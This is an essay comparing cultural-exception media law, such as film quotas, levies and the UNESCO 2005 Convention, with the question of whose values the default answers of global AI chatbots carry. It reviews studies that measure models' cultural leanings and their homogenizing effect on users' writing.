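# What cultural diversity law can teach about governing the default values of global AI systems

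## How states came to protect culture from world markets, and what AI adds

Cultural diversity law is a loose name for the rules states use to keep room for their own films, music and broadcasts in markets that foreign producers would otherwise fill. A quota sets a minimum share of domestic or regional work in what a cinema, station or service offers. A prominence rule requires a service to make certain works easy to find, and a levy makes a media company pay into a fund or invest in local production. Lawyers use the term "cultural exception" for the wider policy of keeping cultural goods and services outside ordinary free-trade rules. Governments first wrote such rules for silent films in the 1920s and are still writing them today, now for streaming services.

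AI systems raise a similar worry. A few systems, most of them from the United States or China, now answer questions and draft text for more than a billion people. Each has value defaults, meaning moral, social or political leanings that appear in its answers when neither the user nor the company running the service has asked for them. These leanings are closer to the values of some societies than to those of others. Cultural diversity law may offer a workable precedent for deciding whose values the systems carry, or it may show that trying to decide this is a mistake.

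### Why cheap imports worried governments

The economic historian Gerben Bakker, in *The Economic History of the International Film Industry*, describes film production costs as fixed and sunk. The producer spends a great deal before anyone buys a ticket, and each sale abroad then brings in revenue at almost no further cost. A producer with a large home market can therefore spend more on each film, recover the money at home and offer the film cheaply abroad. American producers had such a market. Around 1930, according to figures in de Grazia (1989), *Mass Culture and Sovereignty*, the United States had 18,000 cinemas, against 3,730 in Germany, about 3,000 in England and 2,400 in France. Tariffs and closed distribution networks also shielded the American market from foreign films.

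A small producer could not respond by cutting prices, as Bakker shows with an example. A cinema can sell 39,200 hours of seating a week at five cents an hour and has fixed costs of $500. An expensive film that fills every seat brings in $1,960, so if it rents for $1,200, the owner keeps $260. A film that cost half as much and fills half the seats brings in $980, so at half the rental the owner loses $120. To leave the owner the same $260, the cheaper film would have to rent for $220, less than a fifth of the expensive film's rental, even though it draws half the audience.

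In the 1900s, Bakker reports, European companies still supplied at least half the films shown in the United States. American studios then began competing with long, expensive feature films while Europe was at war and short of capital, and by the mid-1910s the European share of the American market had almost disappeared. By late 1924 British companies were making hardly any films. The alarm was about more than trade. De Grazia quotes a London newspaper writer who complained in 1927 that several million Britons, mostly women, had become "temporary American citizens".

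Television followed the same pattern. Hoskins and Mirus (1988), in *Reasons for the US dominance of the international trade in television programmes*, cite an estimate that the United States accounted for 75 percent of program exports by value in 1983. The imbalance in cinema also persisted. Rauch and Trindade (2004), in *Neckties in the Tropics*, found a median American share of 63 percent across three large European and two Asian countries in 2002. They doubt that a big home market alone could produce so high a figure. Audiences usually value foreign work less than similar work from home, and this "cultural discount" gives local producers some shelter. But people also like to see what their friends have seen and can talk about, so a style that is already popular tends to become more so.

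Audiences were not necessarily worse off. Many European critics between the wars thought American films were better lit, better edited and more naturally acted. De Grazia leaves open how far the public chose these films freely and how far trade practices had shut out the alternatives.

### The main steps

- 1920s: Germany capped film imports from January 1921, according to Terra Media's *Quotas and levies*, and Britain, France and Italy had quotas of their own by the end of the decade.
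- 1947: The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, permitted screen quotas, which reserve part of each cinema's screen time for national films; the WTO's *Special Provisions Relating to Cinematograph Films* gives the text.
- 1989: The Council of the European Communities' *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (1989), then known as Television without Frontiers, called for a majority of European works on television "where practicable".
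- 1993: The Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), nearly broke down over film and television, and Europe and the United States, in the words of Burri (2013), in *Trade versus Culture*, "agreed to disagree".
- 2005: Supporters of the cultural exception took their cause to UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, which adopted the Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (the 2005 Convention).
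- 2018: European Union law began to require on-demand services to fill at least 30 percent of their catalogs with European works and to make those works prominent, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European works in the AVMSD* explains.
- 2025: Australia's parliament passed a law that, according to the Australian Government, makes large streaming services spend 10 percent of their Australian program budget, or 7.5 percent of revenue, on new local programs.

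Canada has also been trying to make foreign streaming services pay, but in November 2026 its culture minister still would not say when they would have to, Van Dyk (2026) reported in *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay fair share*.

### How an AI model gets its leanings

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their father, who can no longer live alone, should move in with them and their partner or go into a care home. No answer is simply correct, because any reply has to weigh a child's duty, the couple's wishes and the father's wishes, and societies weigh these differently.

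A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of writing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) points to a tendency in this method to favor what is statistically typical of the training text. If most of the text about aging parents comes from English-language websites, the model will most readily reproduce the assumptions common on those sites.

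In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models grade its attempts, and adjust it to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. The grades reflect the graders' tastes and any guidance the developer gave them. At this stage, a model may learn to set out options for the family or to recommend one.

The grading is usually based on the developer's written rules, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. These rules require the model, for instance, to be even-handed on contested political questions or to respect the user's autonomy. They can look neutral and still bias an answer. An instruction to respect the user's autonomy favors one side of the argument about the father, because it treats the decision as the user's rather than the family's.

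The operator's instructions come last. An operator is a company or public body that builds a service on someone else's model, and it can give the model instructions that apply to every conversation. A church charity could tell its chatbot to stress family duty, and a city's elder-care office could tell its chatbot to describe the local care homes. Users can also change the answer by saying who they are or what they believe. The value default is what the model does when neither the operator nor the user has settled the matter. It matters because most people probably leave the matter open most of the time.

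This process differs from filmmaking in two ways. Media law decides whether a film counts as domestic from facts such as who directed and produced it and where the crew worked. A model's default values are harder to place, because they come from millions of writers, some graders and a rule book, and nobody may have intended them. They are also easier to adapt. A studio that wanted a Danish film as well as an American one had to make a second film, but a developer or operator can change how a finished model answers Danish users with a paragraph of instructions, although how deep such a change goes is a separate question.

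### The argument from analogy

The case for using the media tools on AI needs five premises.

1. A few foreign suppliers dominate. This was plainly true of cinema, and for most countries it is true of AI. The economics are alike too, since a developer pays for research and training before the first customer arrives and each answer afterwards costs little. The likeness is imperfect. Every answer uses some computing power, so further sales are cheap without being free. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a local firm can then build on fixed costs that somebody else has paid. Hollywood never gave its rivals a finished film to re-edit.

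2. Their products carry values. De Grazia describes American films as giving interwar audiences practical lessons in fashion, makeup and courtship, and new figures to identify with, such as the tough working girl. An AI system has a more direct route, because it gives advice on the user's own problem. Researchers have measured leanings in such advice, though the result depends a good deal on how they ask.

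3. Use of these products displaces local culture. In a cinema this was close to mechanical, as a screen that showed a Hollywood film that night could not show a French one. A chatbot's answer takes no screen time from anyone. Displacement would have to work through what people write and think, and here the evidence is thinner. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites experiments and other empirical studies in which AI writing help made people's expression, ideas and cultural style more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect* adds a feedback loop, in which people take up the model's typical phrasing and reasoning and pass them back into public discussion. Both concerns are reasonable, but more uniform prose is some way short of a displaced culture. Personalized models might also behave differently from a single shared one, and *Linguistic Monoculture* tries to work out when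 personalization would preserve variety.

4. States may legitimately resist the displacement. In media most governments have acted as if they may. Burri notes that nearly all WTO members apart from the United States, Japan and New Zealand have been reluctant to open their audiovisual markets by treaty. The American objection was that "national" and "culture" are so hard to define that the policy amounts to disguised protectionism, and that consumers should choose for themselves. AI makes the premise harder to defend. A film quota leaves the content of every film alone, whereas a rule about value defaults would reach into what a system tells people about religion, family or politics.

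5. The legal tools work at acceptable cost. The interwar record is mixed. After Britain's quota law of 1927, Bakker reports, British films rose from 5 to 20 percent of releases by 1930, just as the law required, and American films fell from 80 to 70 percent. Those are counts of films and not of tickets, and Bakker warns that the revenue data needed for a firm verdict are missing. In France the American share of films fell much further, from 80 to 50 percent between 1926 and 1929. Yet de Grazia's counts show French output dropping from 68 films in 1925 to 52 in 1929, while German and other foreign films took up the room that the Americans had lost. A state can push one foreign supplier back without gaining anything of its own.

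If all five premises hold, a state has good reason to adapt quotas, prominence rules, levies or trade exemptions to AI. If one fails, the consequence depends on which. If a foreign default displaces nothing, it is one more of the many influences people already live with. If only the last premise fails, there is still a real problem, but these measures are the wrong remedy for it.

### The rival reading

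Skeptics argue that states were protecting industries and used culture as the respectable justification. Much of the evidence from the 1920s supports them. De Grazia finds that usually only businesses worried about American competition in that decade. American companies then got around film quotas with "quota quickies", deliberately shoddy local films that met the legal minimum but posed no competitive threat. Herriot, the French minister, proposed requiring one French film for every four foreign ones, but settled for one in seven under threat of an American boycott. That was close to what the market already provided.

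After the Second World War, states often restricted film imports to save foreign currency. Guback (1969) recounts in *The International Film Industry* that Britain put a 75 percent duty on imported films in August 1947. A Treasury minister explained that the country could not spare the dollars and denied any wish to help British filmmakers. Belgium, which made few feature films, limited American imports for the same reason. Even the 1989 directive is partly about industry, since its preamble refers to markets large enough for television producers to recover their investments. Hoskins and Mirus also observe that the artists who voice cultural concerns stand to gain from the protection they ask for.

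Guback reports that smaller countries, such as Switzerland, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian states, had no import restrictions designed to save their national cinema. The countries that protected film were mainly those with a film industry to protect. This may be the hardest fact for the cultural account to explain, because if fear for a small culture had been the main motive, we would expect the reverse. Guback explains that a barrier does little good where local producers lack the money and talent to fill the gap. That is a fair explanation, but it means import barriers work only for larger countries, and most countries today lack the money and talent to replace imported AI.

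The industrial reading leaves out the strong cultural nationalism of the 1930s, when governments took a real interest in what a national cinema should be. By the war years, de Grazia writes, Nazi Germany and Mussolini's Italy were trying to build a complete alternative to American mass culture, nationalist in content and open to political manipulation. A government with a say over the default values of AI systems would have a more precise tool than either regime had, since one instruction can change the answers a whole population receives.

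A policy with mixed motives can still protect culture, because a country needs filmmakers to have films of its own. But protecting producers may not protect anything distinctive in what they make. Rauch and Trindade expect protected producers to imitate the dominant style, because audiences have learned to want it. They cite *Comodines*, a hit from Argentina's heavily subsidized film industry of the 1990s, which its promoters billed as the first Hollywood-style movie in Spanish. They also cite clothing. Poorer countries sheltered their garment makers and took over much of the world's production, but office workers in the tropics still wear neckties. A regional AI model, meaning one built in or for a particular country or language community, could likewise end up resembling the leading systems if its makers train it on much the same text and copy those systems' answers.

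## What an AI system's default values are and how they are measured

A value default is the way an AI system's answers lean when the user hasn't asked for any particular leaning. It can be stated in numbers. Suppose a thousand people each ask a chatbot, in their own words, whether an aging father should move in with his child's family or go into a care home, and none mentions a country, a faith or a preference. If 700 replies favor the child's freedom to choose, 100 favor the family's duty and 200 take no side, the default on this question leans toward individual choice. One reply would show very little, because models generate text partly at random and a small change in the question can change the answer.

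A model's leaning also depends on whom it is compared with. Advice that sounds balanced in Stockholm may sound permissive in Lagos, so researchers have to choose a population for comparison. Most choose countries because the survey data are grouped that way. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) describes cultural values as abstract quantities that researchers infer by combining many individuals' answers, and acknowledges that using a country to represent a culture is a "gross simplification".

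An answer is not a default if the prompt names the user's country. Several experiments mix such answers with default ones, which limits what they can prove.

### Facts, fluency and refusals

A model can know a lot about a culture and still favor other values. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) cites a study by Bhagat and colleagues in which models correctly answered roughly 77 percent of factual questions about Indian cultures in English. Yet expert annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88 percent of the stories that models wrote about Indian cultural identities. The models often had the facts but didn't use them. A native reader could correct these mistakes, but nobody can look up whether the father ought to move in. A model that got every festival and dish right might still put the child's career first.

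Fluency is a separate matter too. A chatbot can discuss the father in flawless Hindi and give exactly the advice it gives in English.

Refusals are harder to separate from defaults. A refusal rule decides whether the model answers, and the default is how it leans when it does. But a refusal rule can block one side of an argument more often than the other. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write for, against and neutrally about 14 political and social topics. The models refused to write the case against almost three times as often as the case for, and three models accounted for most of the difference. Those models favor one side in practice, even if the people who wrote the rule only meant to avoid offense.

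### Who supplies the models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that training a leading model costs so much that, until recently, American companies made nearly all of them. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu have since released models that rank near the top of public leaderboards. Exact figures for use by country are hard to find, but Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* that even in Japan, a rich country with a large technology industry, the most widely used generative AI tools are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

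Chinese models can also reach users less visibly, because some of their developers publish the weights. A Brazilian bank could run such a model on its own computers under its own brand without its customers knowing who developed it.

The first premise of the argument from media law, that a few foreign suppliers dominate, therefore holds for most countries. But the supplier is less visible than a film studio was. This matters to users only if models from different countries have different default values.

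### How the survey method works

The usual way to find out is to give a model a questionnaire that people have already filled in.

1. The researcher picks questions with answers from many countries. The usual source is the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey whose seventh wave has 290 items. Haslett and colleagues used 19 of them, which ask how far actions such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).
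2. The researcher puts the same questions to the model and tells it to reply only with a number. Because replies vary, each question goes in several times, here 20, and the average counts as the model's answer.
3. Some people give high marks to everything and others low marks. To remove that habit, the researcher normalizes the marks: subtract the respondent's own average from each mark, then divide by the respondent's own standard deviation, which measures how widely the marks spread. The model's marks get the same treatment.
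4. The researcher compares the two lists by cosine similarity. Multiply the lists item by item, add up the products, and divide by the two lists' lengths multiplied together, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. The result is 1 if the two patterns match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

This example uses invented numbers. Each cell shows the mark, followed in parentheses by the mark minus the column's average.

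| Is it justifiable? | Model | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divorce | 8 (+3) | 9 (+3) | 5 (+1) |
| Casual sex | 6 (+1) | 7 (+1) | 1 (−3) |
| Parents hitting children | 2 (−3) | 5 (−1) | 7 (+3) |
| Claiming benefits without a right to them | 4 (−1) | 3 (−3) | 3 (−1) |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 4 |

In every column the squares of the adjusted marks add up to 20, so each list has a length of √20 and the divisor is 20 in both comparisons. For the model and country A, the products are 9, 1, 3 and 3, which sum to 16 and give a similarity of 16/20, or 0.8. For the model and country B, the products are 3, −3, −9 and 1, which sum to −8 and give −0.4. The model is therefore much closer to country A. Dividing by the standard deviation would change each list's length but not its direction, and the cosine depends only on direction, so the example omits that step.

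The method also leaves out how permissive a population is overall. The score measures only which actions people excuse more readily than others. If people in a country C rated every action two points higher than the model did, at 10, 8, 4 and 6, the country's similarity to the model would be a perfect 1, even though its people are a good deal more permissive.

### Twenty models and two countries

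Haslett and colleagues ran this test on ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They compared each model with individual people and averaged the scores. For the 19 World Values Survey questions, they had answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. They also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how well 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward in line with merit), loyalty, authority and purity describe them. For this questionnaire, they had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people. The prompts in the main test didn't assign the models a nationality, so the answers were defaults.

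On both surveys, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Chinese respondents was .30 lower on average than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only .03 smaller for Chinese-made models than for American ones (about .285 versus .315). On the moral foundations survey, the researchers found no sign that a model's country of origin mattered. Running the surveys in Chinese or telling the models they were Chinese narrowed the gap only slightly.

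The Americans and the models both rated homosexuality and casual sex as easier to justify than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits as harder to justify. On the moral foundations survey, care (concern about hurting others) was the only foundation that helped to explain the gap, and leaving it out shrank the gap by about a third. Americans and models rated care above every other foundation, while Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings.

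Some details weaken the result a little. Five models refused to answer certain questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts, so the main World Values Survey comparison covers fifteen models. The moral foundations survey also separates the two populations poorly, since the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But the researchers found that each of the 20 models leaned toward the Americans by substantially more than the average Chinese answer did.

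Since 2023, the Chinese government has required domestic models to reflect socialist values. The 19 questions are too narrow to show that the state cannot control what its models say, because they cover personal and social conduct rather than politics, where Chinese rules presumably have most effect. The researchers could not use the survey's questions on political regimes and security because Chinese respondents had not answered them.

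The cause of the shared lean is uncertain because none of the leading companies discloses its training data. Haslett and colleagues suggest that about half the text on the web is in English, that Chinese developers may have trained models on the output of American ones (OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this), and that the standard aim of making models "harmless" gives extra weight to care. They also describe a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues with the opposite result, in which two American models gave individualist answers and two Chinese models gave collectivist ones. That study used older models and a human sample of 30 Chinese students. The newer study is much larger, and knowing the developer's nationality would hardly have helped a user predict a model's answers to its questions.

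### Is the lean American?

Comparing a model with only two countries can show which one it is closer to, but not that its values are American. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested ten models with 63 survey items in 11 languages and found them closest to the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models were fairly neutral on most topics and took progressive positions on a few, such as social tolerance. This held whatever country a model came from. Because the group of closest countries includes Japan, "Western" is not quite an accurate label for the models' values either.

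This neutrality complicates the measurement. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the cultural profiles models produced for different countries clustered near the middle of most scales. A measure based on raw distance can therefore make a country with moderate average views seem well represented simply because the models give moderate answers about everything.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared whole distributions of answers instead of averages. It measured how far a model's answers would have to shift along the scale to match those of real people. It tested one model each from the United States, Poland and China, and none fitted its home country best. Of all the pairings of model and country, the Chinese model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, and Chinese respondents had the worst fit. But the researchers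 asked the models to answer as people of a given age, sex, education and country, so the study measured how well models imitate people, not which values they express by default.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measures models' values through the advice they give, since people rarely ask chatbots survey questions. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as an eldest child with a job offer abroad and struggling parents at home. The prompts covered ten countries, and two other AI models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Compared with World Values Survey data, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values would predict, with the largest gaps for Nigeria (1.85) and India (0.82). Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more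 collectivist than the survey baseline, which the paper attributes to old stereotypes of Japan in the training text. Advice on marriage and on women's careers was the most individualist relative to the baseline, while advice on challenging a manager was more deferential than the baseline.

The country baselines look unreliable, though. The audit takes attitudes to divorce from question 45 of the survey, but Haslett and colleagues list divorce as question 185 in the same wave. The audit also puts Japan at the maximum of the divorce scale and Nigeria at the minimum. A national average can reach the end of a scale only if every respondent gives the extreme answer, which is hard to believe. The gaps for individual countries, including the Japanese reversal, deserve little weight until someone has checked them.

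The raw scores, before any comparison, are more useful. Only 300 of the 840 replies were defaults in the strict sense, because the other prompts named the user's country. On a scale where 3 means balanced and higher scores favor the individual, the defaults outside the United States averaged 3.15 for prompts in Hindi and between 3.9 and 4.2 for the other eight countries. That suggests a real lean toward the individual in everyday advice, though the models that scored the replies may share that lean.

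*Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) found a more mixed pattern. The researchers had a Gemini model complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five abstract concepts, 20 times for each of five countries and 20 times with no country named. They measured how close in meaning the default metaphors, those produced with no country named, were to the metaphors for each country. For death, the default metaphors were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones, and for time they were closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones. But for success they were closer to the Japanese metaphors than to the American ones, and for freedom they were closer to the Brazilian ones. For family, the researchers found no significant difference. The study tested one model on a narrow task, and the metaphors the model produced for a country may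 differ from those its people would use. Even so, a system can lean toward different societies on different subjects, and a single label for its values would hide that variation.

The second premise, that the products carry values, still holds in a modest form. Models lean in mostly similar directions, but on many subjects they lean only slightly.

### The objection that survey answers are unstable

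Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such tests measure a property of the model. They gave five leading models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered, then changed only the presentation, such as by reversing the order of the options or asking for an answer in words instead of a number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

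Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives and Chinese lives above American ones, in an experiment that forced the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues offered "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among eleven countries. Its choices again produced a ranking of countries after they removed that option.

They also tested whether a few answers predict the rest. When they grouped countries by only one or two dimensions of culture, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance, in both human and model data, so a model that agrees with Swedes about divorce may not agree with them about authority.

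A single question or a single wording is not enough to infer a model's values, and a forced choice can create the preference it seems to reveal. But Khan and colleagues themselves say that their work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid", and some results are more robust than others.

Averaging over many wordings is one example. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write a case for and a case against every topic, in 16 languages, and then measured where the model's neutral passages fell between the two. Differences in wording within a given model, language and topic produced 88 percent of all the variation, which supports the objection. But after averaging, the pattern across languages and topics was repeatable, with a reliability of .93 between two halves of the data. The average of ten models also predicted the eleventh fairly well, even though the models came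 from nine developers in five countries.

The language of the prompt moved the neutral point most. Language and its interaction with topic explained 62 percent of the variation that was not due to wording, while the choice of model explained 12 percent. Some of the language effect may come from the particular translations, because every model received the same ones. If the result is right, it is a simplification to say that a model has one default, since a user writing in Thai gets a somewhat different one from a user writing in English. The result would also mean that a country would gain little variety by switching suppliers.

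The result from the twenty models is more vulnerable to format effects, because the researchers asked each question in a single answer format. Normalization corrects for a general drift toward high or low numbers, but not for format effects that push some questions up and others down. Such effects seem unlikely to have produced the lean, because they would have to line up with the differences between Americans and Chinese in model after model. Repeating the test with the scale reversed would be an easy way to settle the question.

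### What AI drafts do to people's writing

The third premise is that foreign products displace local culture. For AI, the best evidence comes from experiments on writing.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about a favorite food, a festival and a public figure, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while others received short autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

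With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Both groups' writing changed, but the AI moved Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing more than it moved American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing. A simple classifier distinguished Indian from American essays with 90.6 percent accuracy when they were written without AI and 83.5 percent when they were written with it. For the leave request alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. An email requesting leave doesn't involve food or festivals, so the AI affected tone and phrasing as well as subject matter. Better grammar does not seem to explain the increased similarity, because the AI reduced grammatical errors by a similar amount in both groups.

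Two essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, illustrate the loss. One participant, writing without the suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used them, wrote about sweets, gifts and joyous gatherings, much of which would fit any holiday.

The effects are small, and the evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest. The researchers compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic, so the essays of 53 people in the group without AI yielded 2,784 pairs. Tests that count each pair as a separate observation overstate how certain the results are.

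In a September 2026 experiment by Sakai and colleagues, a direct AI draft made Japanese participants' emails more direct, and an indirect one made American participants' emails less direct. The 86 Japanese and 89 American participants, all in full-time jobs, wrote to an imaginary boss in their own language. Each wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect draft full of apologies and polite hedges. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more apologies and hedges than the American ones. The direct draft reduced the Japanese participants' use of them by 3.7 per 100 words, while the indirect draft hardly changed it. The indirect draft increased the Americans' use by 4.9 per 100 words, and the direct draft made little difference.

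Much of this is close to mechanical, because on average more than 85 percent of the words in a finished email came from the draft, so the email kept the draft's style. The researchers had also picked the drafts for the greatest possible contrast. When they gave GPT, Claude and Gemini no instructions about style, all three used more apologies and hedges if the prompt was in Japanese. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese will therefore usually get something less jarring than the direct drafts in the experiment. The experiment does show that people readily send what the AI gives them, so the default is important whoever sets it.

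### From style to belief

A Japanese employee who sends a blunt email may still think it is blunt. The Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct drafts (87 percent) than of the indirect ones (90 percent), so some of them probably noticed the mismatch. Sakai and colleagues state that they measured the style of single emails, not the norms of the people who wrote them.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that participants' preferences had changed. Three essays that Indian participants wrote with AI named sushi as a favorite food, and none written without it did. Among Indian participants, 44 percent of those writing with AI chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54 percent of those writing without it. With 36 people in one group and 24 in the other, differences of this size could easily be chance, and the researchers call only for further study.

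Firmer evidence that AI can change opinions comes from a different kind of experiment. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted their own views toward the model's. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with a similar result for social issues. In both, the assistant favored one side. An ordinary default is milder, and on most survey topics it is close to neutral. Its influence might still add up over years of daily use, or people might get used to it and discount it.

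The displacement that worried film ministers means people losing something they would otherwise have kept. Neither writing experiment could show this, because each lasted a single session and nobody returned later to write without the AI. A better test would follow heavier and lighter users of the AI, similar in other ways, for a year or more and then compare what they write and believe on their own.

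## Whether an AI system's values count as cultural expression in law

A government that dislikes the values of foreign AI systems can regulate chatbots at home without UNESCO's permission, but it may need to justify its rules if a trading partner objects. It could cite UNESCO's 2005 Convention, in which member states reaffirmed their right to protect and promote the diversity of cultural expressions on their own territory. Whether that right covers an AI system's values depends largely on the eight definitions in Article 4, which states adopted 17 years before ChatGPT appeared.

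### The definitions in Article 4

The definitions in UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) build on one another. Cultural content means "symbolic meaning, artistic dimension and cultural values" that "originate from or express cultural identities". A value therefore counts only if it comes from or expresses some group's identity, and the treaty does not protect content itself. Both limits make it harder to use the words "cultural values" to bring AI within the treaty.

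The treaty protects the diversity of cultural expressions, which must have cultural content and "result from the creativity of individuals, groups and societies". A traditional lullaby meets both requirements. The custom of taking in elderly parents carries values just as plainly, but it fails the second requirement because it is a way of living rather than something people composed, performed or made.

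Cultural activities, goods and services are those that "embody or convey cultural expressions", regardless of their commercial value. For example, a novel embodies an expression and a bookshop conveys one. The definition also contains an awkward qualification about considering the product as "a specific attribute, use or purpose". This seems to mean that the same product can be cultural in one use and not in another, so a chatbot might count as cultural when it tells stories but not when it does accounts.

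Cultural policies and measures are state actions that either focus on "culture as such" or aim to directly affect cultural expressions, including people's access to them. A measure can therefore qualify even if it regulates something that is not a cultural expression. For example, a rule about smart television home screens regulates software, but it affects which films people find.

### Culture in the wide sense and the narrow one

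UNESCO has used a much wider idea of culture elsewhere. Its 2001 declaration on cultural diversity, quoted by Letrône (2026) in *Le droit international de la culture au défi des médias synthétiques*, counts ways of living together, value systems, traditions and beliefs as culture, as well as arts and letters. A chatbot's stance on family duty would easily fit that definition. The 2005 Convention, however, does not define culture. The July 2004 draft did, as Bernier (2004) records in *Preliminary Draft of the Convention*, but the final text omits the definition.

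Bernier, one of the independent experts UNESCO appointed to write that draft, explained that the treaty was meant to protect only cultural contents and artistic expressions, a narrower field than "culture in the sociological sense". He also proposed limiting cultural content to the concrete results of creative work by artists and cultural industries. That wording would have excluded value defaults, but states kept "cultural values". Delegates had already disagreed at the first negotiating meeting over whether the treaty should cover content touching on language and religion, according to an American diplomatic cable, WikiLeaks' *Cable 05PARIS329* (2005).

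The drafting history therefore partly supports both readings. The narrow reading still seems better, because the creativity requirement achieves much of what Bernier wanted from his definition. Even on a broad reading of "cultural values", the treaty protects them only as the content of something people created.

### Dual nature

The preamble describes cultural activities, goods and services as both economic and cultural, because they convey identities, values and meanings. It concludes that states must not treat them as having only commercial value. Lawyers call this combination of economic and cultural value their dual nature, and it is the main justification for the cultural exception in trade. For example, a ticket to a Danish film is an ordinary sale, but the film also lets Danes see their own lives on screen. In UNESCO's *Operational Guidelines on the Implementation of the Convention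 in the Digital Environment* (2017), the member states confirmed that expressions "produced with digital tools" also have this dual nature.

Under the preamble, cultural goods have a dual nature because they convey values, but this applies only to things that already count as cultural. A chatbot therefore has to satisfy Article 4 first, and conveying values isn't enough to give it a dual nature. Employment contracts and doctors' advice also convey values, and nobody puts them outside ordinary trade rules for that reason.

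### Technological neutrality

Technological neutrality is the principle that the Convention applies in the same way whatever technology people use, so a computer-animated film has the same standing as a hand-drawn one. The principle comes from the phrase "whatever the means and technologies used", at the end of Article 4's definition of cultural diversity, and isn't among the eight guiding principles in Article 2. The 2017 guidelines nevertheless call it a principle of the Convention. *Implementation of the Convention* (Guèvremont, Bernier and colleagues, 2013) does too, and concludes that the Convention's provisions are relevant in any environment.

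The principle answers the objection that the treaty can't apply to AI because its drafters never imagined chatbots, but it doesn't remove the creativity requirement. In Article 4, the phrase refers to ways of creating, producing, distributing and enjoying art. Under it, states must ignore which tool an artist used, but the wording still presupposes an artist.

### The demand for a human creator

Article 4 covers expressions that result from the creativity of individuals, groups and societies. It does not contain the word "human", but all of these are people, and AI models are not listed. Xanthaki (2025), the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, reaches the same result from a theory of creativity. In *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, she describes human expression as a process that involves conscious decisions and emotional engagement, and argues that purely synthetic material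 "is not creative", even when its quality is very good. Other definitions of creativity consider only whether the result is new, surprising and valuable, and some AI output would meet them. The treaty can be applied without settling this disagreement, because its definition depends on whose creativity produced the expression.

The words "result from" are loose enough that a model's output could meet the human creativity requirement by being traced back to the millions of people who wrote the model's training text. But everything a model generates would then result from human creativity, so the requirement would exclude nothing.

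The developer's rule book is a better candidate for a cultural expression. People wrote OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution and chose the values in them, so such a document might itself qualify. A model's default values are harder to treat as a cultural expression, because the rule book is only one of their sources. Letrône, considering the same question for copyright, finds little case for giving developers rights in what their models generate, since developers are not engaged in artistic creation.

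UNESCO is now revising its guidelines, and the draft would make the human requirement explicit. The draft separates human cultural expressions from content generated purely by AI, which could not receive the same protection. It would also preserve the cultural status of works that people make with AI's help and recognize a right for creators to use AI.

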